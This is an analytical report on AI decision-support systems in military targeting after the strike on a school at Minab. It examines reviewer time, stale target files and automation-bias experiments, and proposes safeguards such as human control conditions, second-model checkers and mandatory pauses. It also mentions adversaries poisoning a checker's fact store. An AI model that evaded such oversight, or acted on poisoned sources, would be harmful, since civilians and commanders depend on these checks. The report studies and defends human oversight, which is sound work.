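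Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer needs to check. In that time, she could open a recent image of the cold store, look it up on a public map and read the two reports about fishermen, but she couldn't watch the quay overnight. Even the ten-minute check would have left time to search online for the building in Minab, though a reviewer may still spend all ten minutes confirming that the coordinates match the file.

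With software that puts every source on one screen, a reviewer may also be able to check as much in ten minutes as in an hour of moving between eight systems. A fall in review time alone is therefore weak evidence that review has become worse. It is more worrying when nobody measures how many errors the shorter review catches.

### How old is the file?

Reviewers had seen many of the targets in Iran before the day of the strike, although the calculation so far assumes they had not. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months, "and in some cases, years", of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Israel's military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building lists.

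Preparation gives reviewers much more time to check each target. If 20 reviewers had been on duty for the four weeks before the war, they could have spent more than 13 hours on each of 1,000 targets. For the 13,000 targets that US forces eventually struck, they would have had about an hour each, though staff can't have known all of those targets in advance.

But vetting done years ago, however many hours it took, doesn't show what a building is now. In March, three people familiar with US vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Each location in the target database has an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current, but another source said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts doing that work. Planners also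 added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which would have left less time for the old files.

The more useful calculation is therefore how often a team can get round the whole list:

years between checks = (number of files × hours per check) / (analysts × working hours per year)

Suppose a command keeps 10,000 files, a proper check takes four hours, and an analyst works 1,800 hours a year. Twenty analysts who did nothing else could check each file about once every 13 months, while five would need about four and a half years.

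Even the smaller team would have reached the Minab file twice in the decade after the school got its own fence. But staff reportedly did review the building several times, so more frequent checks of the same kind might have changed nothing. The four hours must be spent finding out what is there today. For fixed targets, the most important shortage of time may therefore come in the years before a war, when checking has no deadline and little funding.

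### Who sets the deadline?

Planned targets leave far more time for checking than urgent ones. Shanahan said that an urgent target can go from nomination to the commander's decision in "single-digit minutes". The distinction matters for oversight because the attacker chooses some deadlines itself rather than having them imposed by the enemy.

| Situation | Who sets the deadline | What a day's delay costs |
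|---|---|---|
| A missile is flying towards a base | The enemy | Possibly everyone on the base |
| A launcher is preparing to move | Mostly the enemy | The launcher escapes and may fire later |
| Ships are in port on the first morning of a war | The attacker, who chose the date | The ships may disperse |
| A building has been in the database for ten years | The attacker | Usually little |
| Headquarters wants more targets this week | The attacker | A lower total |

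The United States chose the date of the attack at Minab, so the officers who reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence were short of time because of a deadline their own side had set. A planned attack needs surprise, and some targets lose their value within hours. These reasons justify fixing the starting time but not the number of targets, because a commander can open a campaign with the 800 targets that staff have checked and leave the other 200 for the following days.

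Officers took the target at Minab for a Guard facility on the standing list, and Shanahan suspects that it was approved quickly for that reason. If he is right, familiarity shortened the review more than urgency did, and a wrong entry would have received less scrutiny the longer it had been on the list.

The White House accounting that Klare cites includes 1,450 industrial targets, such as factories, which are fixed in place. It also includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets, some of which can move. The published categories don't show how many of the 13,000 strikes were urgent. Without that figure, officials can't use the danger from mobile launchers to justify the pace of the whole campaign.

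Staff may also get used to rushing decisions about planned targets, such as warehouses, if they use the same screen and approval steps for urgent ones, such as launchers.

### What happens to the time saved?

Supporters of these systems reasonably argue that if software does in seconds what used to take analysts days, the analysts can spend the time they save on checking. Shanahan used to argue this too. He told the panel that he would love to see targeting staff and intelligence analysts get "a little bit more time back in their lives to review things", but that he was no longer sure it would happen because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

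The public evidence mostly supports his doubt. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May, the Pentagon's AI chief (Stanley, 2026) said that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He gave no figures for how long people spend on verification or how many proposed targets they reject. He wrote that the war had settled whether the technology works, and that the remaining task was to work out how to expand it. That conclusion is premature if "works" includes identifying buildings correctly.

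In the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, the gain was a much smaller staff, with 1,980 fewer posts. A force could instead move a tenth of those posts into checking, which would add 198 reviewers, or 66 on each of three shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, they could spend another 95 minutes on each target. By contrast, Central Command's civilian harm staff reportedly fell from ten people to one before the war.

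Israel's record is no more reassuring, even if the alleged 20-second reviews of Lavender's names were not typical. Its military reduced the evidence it required for targets at the start of the war, just when software was supplying more of them than ever.

Some evidence points the other way. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the United States was "surging analysts" to vet targets as conditions changed, but not how many there were or what they found. Stanley told Congress that Maven's teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, which would be fast enough to help check a doubtful building, though not a moving launcher. The functions added to Maven after Minab could make checks faster and better. This evidence suggests that a force could use the time it saves to check targets more carefully, but no force appears to have published figures showing that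 it has done so.

Such figures would be fairly easy to collect. A command could record how many minutes reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected, before and after it adopted the software. It would then need to compare the approved files with what the strikes hit. Feldstein and Shanahan both asked for such a study after the Iran war. Shanahan wants it to compare people alone, software alone and the two together, so that nobody holds software to a standard that people have never met.

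### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon's priorities make it less likely that commanders will spend the time saved on checking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January, seven weeks before the war (Department of War, 2026). He told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

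Most of the memorandum's demands for speed concern how the Pentagon buys and installs software, which is separate from how long an officer looks at a target. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and the list of obstacles to eliminate includes those in testing and certification. There is a sensible case for some of this, because slow approval is one reason outdated vision models stay in service, and a model that can recognise new enemy equipment may prevent mistakes.

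Faster purchasing can still weaken review. Thirty days leaves little time to find out where a new model goes wrong in military use, and replacing models often gives analysts less chance to learn how each one behaves. Shanahan liked about 80 percent of the strategy but objected to pursuing speed regardless of the consequences. He was not convinced that the Pentagon was independently evaluating advanced commercial models before using them in combat, although he said the companies themselves had recommended such evaluation.

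The strategy also covers targeting. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed and operational cycle time for all seven projects and made them a focus of monthly reports to his deputy. Funding for AI efforts will depend partly on measures of usage and "mission impact". The memorandum does not call for a count of wrong assessments or of errors that reviewers catch. A project manager who adds a second human check to Agent Network may therefore have to report a longer cycle time without a figure for the mistakes the check prevented.

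## Which safeguards would keep humans in control?

A project manager who wants to defend a second human check against the demand for speed needs evidence that the check works, but there is little. Kahn and colleagues note that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited, so most of the useful experiments come from medicine, courts and social media. Nearly every proposal is meant to provide meaningful human control, which requires more than giving a person an approve button.

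### Two conditions for control

The best-known theory of human control comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about weapons, but their idea of a system includes its operators and the interfaces that support their decisions. They argue that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop" without controlling anything. Their theory sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

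Tracking means that the whole system, people included, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It must respond to facts as well, because a commander who wants to spare children has to know that they are there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A method of finding out whether children are at a target tracks the truth if:

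- when children are there, the method leads its user to believe that they are;
- when no children are there, it does not lead its user to believe that they are.

Both must hold across a wide range of circumstances, so a correct answer today is not enough. In one of their examples, a model distinguishes photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The entry for the building in Minab had the same flaw, because it described a naval facility both when the building was part of the base and when it was a school.

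Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one designer or user who understands the system properly. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this understanding must be both moral and technical. People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is to blame for having decided to drink. Similarly, pilots have a duty to check in advance, or have others check, that the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. On this view, an officer who relies on Maven to flag old data should first find out whether it does, and Palantir and the Pentagon should make that easy to find out.

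A system can also do what an officer asks and still work against the officer's wider purposes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as tracking reasons close to the action but failing to track more distant ones. When an Israeli officer lowered the cut-off to get more names, the software supplied them, but this may not have served the army's more distant aim of attacking fighters and not their neighbours.

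### Control in advance

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the tracking condition demands too much. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose, even when a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs the room warmer. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood holds that the owner still controls it, though carelessly, and is at fault for forgetting the colleague.

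In Wood's own account, humans exercise most of their control before the action. He imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration, and might therefore mistake a bulldozer for one. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out only at night, and limit how far and how long it travels. Armies already control anti-tank mines and long-range artillery in this way. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, and he rules out systems that keep learning in the field.

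Advance limits work well for a narrow detector, which an army could permit in a closed shipping zone and forbid near fishing grounds. They work less well for an assessment such as "this building is a naval facility". If a commander had restricted the software to naval facilities in one district on the first day of the war, the school in Minab would still have met every limit, because it was wrongly described as a naval facility. Such limits can keep a system out of places where people know it fails, but somebody still has to check what the building is.

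Others doubt that "control" is the right word for decision support. At a panel reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska said that the word reduces a complicated relationship to a yes-or-no question. It also suggests that a person judges independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the person's influence from the machine's. She added that an officer with five hours uses such a system very differently from an officer with one hour. These are good reasons to replace the yes-or-no question with several questions about degree.

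### A short test

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing list of what makes an overseer effective. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted officer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. On Woodcock's panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC added time to deliberate. Together with tracking and tracing, these conditions suggest five questions about anyone who approves an assessment.

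| Requirement | Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can this person see the sources, their dates and any conflicting evidence? | The screen shows a label and a score |
| Time | Can they check the weakest claim before the deadline? | Reviews get shorter whenever the list gets longer |
| Competence | Have they caught this system's typical errors in realistic tests? | The unit records only how often staff agree with the software |
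| Authority | Can they stop or delay the strike without damaging their career? | Nobody has ever done so |
| Accountability | Will a known person have to answer for the result? | Nobody can reconstruct who relied on what |

A reviewer needs all five, at least to some degree. An expert with complete information and enough time still has no control if a superior can ignore the expert's objection. At Minab, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings had authority and at least some information, but they lacked time. While the inquiry remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone will be held accountable for the result.

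### Tests, limits and training before use

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test decision support systems on simulated "military ranges", under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. CSET wants regular certification of the units that use them. Such tests can reveal misread images, unreliable confidence scores and careless review before these problems cause deaths. They take days or weeks, but they don't reduce the time available for checking a target in wartime.

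Cyber intelligence offers some evidence that realistic tests matter. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice security questions correctly, against an average of 72 percent for 30 human experts. Another study gave language models analysts' actual work of sorting incoming reports, searching further and drafting an assessment. None produced reports on complex attackers that analysts would accept. Those models are now old, and newer ones should do better, but a buyer who had seen only the multiple-choice results would have badly misjudged how the software would do the job.

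Tests also need enough cases. Suppose trainers hide *n* out-of-date entries among the target files and the reviewers catch every one. At 95 percent confidence,

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / *n*

Reviewers who catch all 30 planted entries could still be missing one in ten. Trainers would need a perfect result on about 300 to show that the rate is below 1 percent. They should plant wrong database entries as well as misread images, since reviewers who are good at spotting one may have no way to spot the other.

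Commanders can also limit the tasks a system is used for, which takes almost no time. CSET recommends that they decide when, where and in what context staff may use it. This addresses unfamiliar conditions and rare targets, although the force gives up whatever the software would have found outside the limits. The support for such limits is mainly arithmetic, because a much larger share of the same detector's alarms are false where real targets are rare. Limits can also cover what the software may claim. An army could let its software point out a vehicle beside the cold store but forbid it to state what the building is for. Staff will be tempted to loosen such limits when targets run short, as Israeli officers did with the cut-off, so the software should enforce them and record who changes them.

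CSET also wants operators to pass examinations before they work on lethal operations. Skill gives people only limited protection from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. On the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

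A general warning that software makes mistakes seems to achieve little at first. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample. In the first phase, people who had been warned misclassified 32 percent of those samples, compared with 35 percent for people who had not been warned and 4 percent for people who worked without AI. The warned group did clearly better in the second phase, with 15 percent wrong against 24 percent for the unwarned group. Practice on files where an officer's particular system has failed therefore looks like a better use of training time than a general warning. It would also show how often officers catch the system's errors, which no army has published.

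### Judging the target before the software does

Once a system is in use, the most studied safeguard is to have people record their own judgment before they see the system's answer. An analyst, for example, looks at an image, writes down what she thinks the vehicle is, and then sees the system's label. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a person starts from the system's answer and adjusts it too little.

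In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the first experiment, 150 participants judged three cases each. A supposed AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Half saw its assessment before giving their own judgment and half saw it afterwards. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before judging the case.

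The design imitated RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because officials also confirm many low ratings. Even so, people who had studied each prisoner independently seem unlikely to agree with the software that often.

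*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which steps that interrupt automatic acceptance of AI output reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such steps failed in an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI that became less reliable over time. Half of them judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. Only three of these 24 people reported noticing the decline, the same number as in the other half.

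So judging first may protect a single decision without revealing that a model is getting worse. Armies could use the same procedure to detect a decline if they kept the first judgments. If analysts disagreed with the software on 5 percent of vehicles in March and 15 percent in April, someone should find out why, even if no individual analyst had noticed a change.

Independent judgments would require a moderate number of extra staff. If each judgment takes ten minutes, the average of 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign would require 57 hours of work, or about seven more people on eight-hour shifts. The thousand targets of the first day would require 21 people. Morale may be the bigger obstacle, because the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones that users find frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution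 Plans* (2026). A tired analyst can also get through the step with a cursory answer such as "vehicle".

In the case of the cold store, the software would have to hide the database entry as well as the model's label. A human clerk entered "naval storage", and an analyst who starts from that description is already anchored to it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists related measures, including a requirement that reviewers give a written reason for agreeing with a recommendation as well as for rejecting it. This is sensible, because reviewers could otherwise agree with one click but would have to write a paragraph to disagree. The paper also recommends that auditors re-examine a sample of agreements for signs of rubber-stamping. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer would also agree with very good software nearly every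 time.

### Blocking old files

A date check would have addressed the failure at Minab most directly. Software would calculate how long ago someone last verified a building's use and, if that exceeded a set limit, block the file until an analyst had checked again. The software would need to block outdated files because the databases already contained warnings about age, and commanders reportedly bypassed them. The system could still allow emergency overrides, each recorded with a name and a reason.

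A file's age has to be counted from the right event. If each earlier review of the Minab building had reset the count, the file would have looked recent.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 planned targets have files that are too old, and checking each one properly takes four hours. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would finish in six days, which a government that has spent months planning a war can usually spare. A block on old files would not help with a building that changed hands last month, and a very short age limit would stop so many files that officers would override it out of habit. The case for a block is inferred from one disaster, and its value elsewhere depends on how many of the wrong files are also old.

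A second source also protects against recent changes if it is independent of the first. Davison recommended this kind of cross-checking so that users would not depend on the machine's output alone. Searching public maps and business listings takes minutes, whereas watching a quay requires a drone for a whole night. Commanders under pressure may relax the requirement early, as the Israeli military did with Lavender.

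Public sources contain errors too. Palmieri and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.96 million Twitter posts from 48 professional intelligence communities, which found that about 9 percent of the content was misinformation. In a much smaller test, ten professionals who search for cyber threats were as likely to believe fake reports as real ones. An enemy could also falsify a public source, for example by listing a barracks as a school.

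An army can guard against mistaken strikes by requiring less evidence to delay a strike than to approve one. A listing for an ice merchant should be enough to delay a strike on a cold store while someone investigates, but a post about missiles there should not be enough to approve it. The enemy could exploit this rule by inventing ice merchants to delay attacks. Attackers would have to weigh that delay against the harm of striking a real merchant's store.

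### Showing the case against the target

Software can also present evidence for several answers instead of recommending one. The best evidence for this approach comes from Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the part of German criminal law that each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one recommended law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance.

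Everyone in the two AI groups received good help on one illegal post and bad help on another. The bad help pointed both groups to the same wrong law. In the two-sided version, the researchers made the arguments for that law stronger, so participants still had to resist a bias in the material.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
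| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance. It was greatest when the AI chose a law close to the correct one. That is encouraging for targeting, because a mature system's remaining mistakes are likely to be plausible. Describing a harbour building as naval storage, for example, is a much harder mistake to spot than describing it as a tank.

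The loss of 4.7 points when the AI was right may be chance, but it matters if it is real. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The two-sided display then produces more correct answers overall if

0.74*e* + 0.82(1 − *e*) > 0.46*e* + 0.867(1 − *e*)

which holds when *e* is above about 0.14. With an AI that erred in only 5 percent of cases, people would make about three more mistakes per hundred with the two-sided display than with a single recommendation. An army might still prefer it, because the mistakes differ in kind. A commander who wrongly spares a barracks can usually return to it.

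The display added 32 seconds, or about 16 percent. Target files contain more material than social media posts, so the delay would be longer in a targeting cell. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches human-machine teams, told the 2023 panel that a system could show the pros and cons of each course of action, but warned that users may not have time to consider much information.

The two-sided display didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their decisions, so auditors who read those reasons may struggle to tell good decisions from bad ones. It also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad law, 91.7 percent of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5 percent of those who saw one recommendation. The difference may be due to chance, but it is no sign of greater caution, and a commander using such a display may describe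 a building correctly and still choose too large a bomb.

The participants were members of the public, and the AI was wrong in half of the cases counted. The earlier experiment by Palod and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from two-sided arguments, which could have been due to chance. Two-sided arguments are worth testing with real target files, and a cheap trial would be enough to begin with.

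### People whose job is to object

A commander could also assign an officer to argue that the target is civilian. This would address a problem that no display can fix: everyone in the room expects the same answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites an experiment in which people relied less on bad AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. This is stronger evidence for having people question suggestions themselves than for assigning an officer to object. An officer who objects to everything because the job requires it soon becomes easy to ignore, so the role should rotate, and the dissenter should have the power to hold a non-urgent target for a day.

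Civilian harm specialists have an advantage over a colleague playing a part because they bring different information, such as no-strike lists and maps of where people live. They also examine the estimate of how many people a strike would kill, which can be wrong even when the building is described correctly. Ten specialists working eight hours a day and spending half an hour on each target could examine 160 targets a day. That is nearly half the average daily number of targets in Iran, but only 16 percent of the first day's. The single specialist who reportedly remained at Central Command could have examined 16 a day.

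When operators don't have time to review every target carefully, someone has to choose which ones get the closest attention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, but a study by Faas and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this would produce careful review. Small groups of experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's known weaknesses and on borderline grades.

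Targeting staff could sort targets by risk and spend most of their time on buildings near homes, files with a single source and descriptions not confirmed recently. A launcher photographed that morning in open desert needs less checking. But sorting can repeat the original mistake, because a school wrongly filed as a "naval facility" would look low-risk. A random sample of apparently easy targets should therefore get the full check too, and finding a school among them would show that the sorting is wrong.

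### Can a second AI check the first?

A second model could check the summary against all eleven reports about the cold store in seconds and flag that it omitted the fishermen. It could also compare every date in a file, search public maps for the building, and repeat this for 10,000 other files overnight. People miss such discrepancies mostly because they don't have time to look for them. Maven's new functions after Minab are meant to do some of this checking.

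When a second model checks the first, its independence matters more than its intelligence. If both read the same wrong database entry, the second will confirm the first, just as human reviewers did with the Minab file. Two products built on the same language model may also share tendencies from its training, in which case their agreement would look like corroboration but add almost no evidence.

Palmieri and colleagues describe several systems that check their own work. One made its reports more balanced and factually consistent by reviewing its drafts. Another compares each new claim with a store of facts it gathered earlier, but its developers published no figures for how well this works. The review also describes how an adversary can plant false reports that enter such a store. The check would then reject true reports that contradict them. Because these systems check themselves, they are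 only partial evidence of how well a separate checker would work. A separate checker should do better if it has different data.

A checker also produces false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong, and the second model catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the correct ones. It raises 114 flags, of which 16 identify real errors. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the flags takes 38 hours. That is worthwhile if it prevents 16 wrongful strikes, but an officer may review the next flag less carefully after dismissing six false alarms in a row.

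The second model would be most useful if it had sources that the first did not have and the narrower task of finding evidence that the target is civilian. It should be able to hold a file back but never to clear one. Staff at Minab reportedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance, and an official AI checker would make that mistake more tempting. Trainers should tell staff plainly what the checker cannot detect.

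### After the strike

The remaining proposals work too late for the people under the first bomb. They are supposed to protect those under the next one.

| Safeguard | How it works | Failure it addresses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Software records its sources, scores, settings and screens, and who approved what | Nobody can tell what role AI played | Almost none during use |
| Incident reports | A designated officer collects software flaws, user mistakes and near misses | Units repeat one another's errors | Perhaps an hour per incident |
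| A named accountable person | One individual answers for each engagement that involved AI | Responsibility spreads until nobody has it | Little, beyond the checks that person insists on |
| A mandatory pause | A grave incident suspends the system in similar missions | The same fault causes another strike | Days or weeks |

Logs would have let Central Command answer the question about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. To be useful, they must record what the officer saw on the screen, because an officer may not have seen a date that was three clicks away. Logs also achieve little unless somebody acts on what they reveal. Israeli officers were slow to act when their estimates of civilian presence were faulty.

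CSET proposes incident reporting modelled on the armed services' existing accident-safety programmes, with a "responsible AI officer" in each unit in charge of it. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable, because units can learn the same lesson from a school wrongly listed as a target whether or not someone notices the error before the strike. People will report such incidents only if they expect the report to lead to a fix rather than punishment.

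Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for things they couldn't control is unfair and difficult to enforce in court. The demand for a named person to blame could lead to this. If the Pentagon named a captain who had only 90 seconds and a five-line summary, it would be making the captain a scapegoat. The responsible person should be senior enough to demand more time or refuse the strike. Naming that person before the operation would give them a strong motive to ask how old the file is.

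The mandatory pause is the most contentious proposal. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. He compares this to software companies' practice of halting new feature releases when a service fails too often. The ICRC has similarly recommended that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about the systems' reliability or legality.

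By Hudson's own figures, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a broad pause would seriously disrupt operations. Suspending Maven everywhere could delay the response to a launcher that was about to fire. After Minab, "comparable missions" could have meant planned strikes on buildings whose descriptions nobody had recently confirmed, and few of those strikes were urgent.

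Suspending only the software might also have left the fault in place, because planners who went back to older methods would have used the same database entry. The suspension has to cover the suspect data as well. A commander who would lose a valuable tool by admitting civilian deaths has a reason not to admit them, so somebody outside the command should decide what counts as credible evidence.

### Combining human and machine command

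In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) combine several of these measures in a model of command called SYNTHComm. Both work at the National Defense University, which educates senior American officers, but they write in a personal capacity. Their model divides autonomy into five levels, from software that assists to systems that act by themselves, and assigns a form of human engagement to each. Most decision support falls in the lowest two levels, where people are supposed to validate the software's output and question its assumptions. The model also requires checkpoints at set levels of escalation, transparent outputs, and a log of decisions that auditors can read.

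The most attractive feature of Annett and Giordano's proposal is that a commander can adjust the level of autonomy to the risk. A building in a town would get deeper review than a missile in flight. They also recognise that people may lose influence before they see any options, a problem that a rule about final approval would not address.

This adjustment is also the proposal's weak point, because it allows more autonomy in time-sensitive operations and the attacker often decides what is time-sensitive. A commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first morning could describe all of them that way. The proposal doesn't set the thresholds at which the checkpoints apply or say who may lower them, and it includes no test results. Klonowska's objection about human control in general, made three years earlier, also applies here. SYNTHComm relies on machines for speed and prediction and on people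 for context and judgment, but the cold store's commander would be judging a context that software had already summarised.

Many designs for human oversight have not been fully tested. In the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, researchers had proposed human oversight in five of nine areas of intelligence and cyber work. They had partly evaluated it in two and fully in none. No study measured whether AI support led to better decisions. The review covers only open-source intelligence and cyber investigations, which are easier to study than targeting because most of the material is public.

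A recent Brazilian design has the same gap. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) sends every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons through a "human-approval gate", with a justification that the officer can trace to its sources. That would satisfy much of the information requirement. How well the gate works will depend on how many recommendations arrive in an hour and what happens to an officer who refuses approval.

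## What do law, policy and contracts require?

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack, and those duties are the same whether an analyst, a database or a language model described the target. It has no rule about approval gates or software of any kind. US policy has detailed rules for weapons that act by themselves but covers software that only gives advice in much less detail. Contracts became a third possible source of limits in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed what a supplier's terms could forbid.

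### "Everything feasible"

Under international humanitarian law, whether civilian harm is excessive depends on how the harm attackers expect compares with the military advantage they expect. The duty to take precautions is more directly relevant to wrong descriptions. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the treaty, but the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

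"Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A staff that has spent months planning an attack can check far more than a crew under missile fire. Better tools also make more checks feasible. A command whose software can compare a target with public maps in seconds will struggle to argue that it couldn't have made the comparison. The functions added to Maven after Minab may therefore have raised the standard for American planners.

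The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a building such as a school or a house is civilian. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual. The presumption gives limited protection because information that the target is military, such as a database entry reading "naval storage", can displace it. The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, so a score of 83 percent doesn't by itself settle whether striking the cold store is lawful.

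### What could the commander have known?

Courts judge a commander by what was known at the time. In the winter of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway burned because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948. It thought he had misjudged the danger but could honestly have believed in it, given the information he had.

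Later courts required more than an honest belief. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal considered what a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected. A commander who ignores a warning on the screen may therefore be at fault even if he sincerely believes the description beneath it.

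It is harder to say what information counts as available. A commander who never saw the analyst's 2019 note about the school at Minab has a fairly good defence, but the United States as a whole has a much weaker one because the note was in its own files.

Decision support could make such defences more common. The more a system filters out, the less its user knows, and a commander who saw only a reassuring five-line summary is easier to excuse than one who read all eleven reports. Lawyers can limit this effect by asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary. The answer would depend partly on whether the unit had tested the software on similar targets and whether officers had learned in training what it doesn't check.

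### Who answers for a mistake that was reasonable?

Minab has a close precedent in the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the strike.

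A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the aircrew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was not responsible for having been given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The committee could have reasoned in much the same way if software had produced the wrong address.

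Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The UN found that the Minab strike likely meets the definition of a war crime. Whether that finding holds will depend heavily on what the officers who reportedly bypassed the age warnings understood them to mean. Simple carelessness usually leads to discipline at most. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime.

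A state can be responsible even if nobody in it committed a crime. If US forces failed to take feasible precautions, the United States broke its obligations, no matter how the failure was divided among analysts, engineers and commanders. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a breach. The answer matters to the families because, without a breach, any payment from the government is voluntary.

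Suppliers are well protected from lawsuits, at least in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 against the US government and companies that had helped build the AEGIS system. The court held that the law bars claims over combat activities in wartime, and it extended this protection to the companies. A family from Minab that sued Palantir would probably face the same argument.

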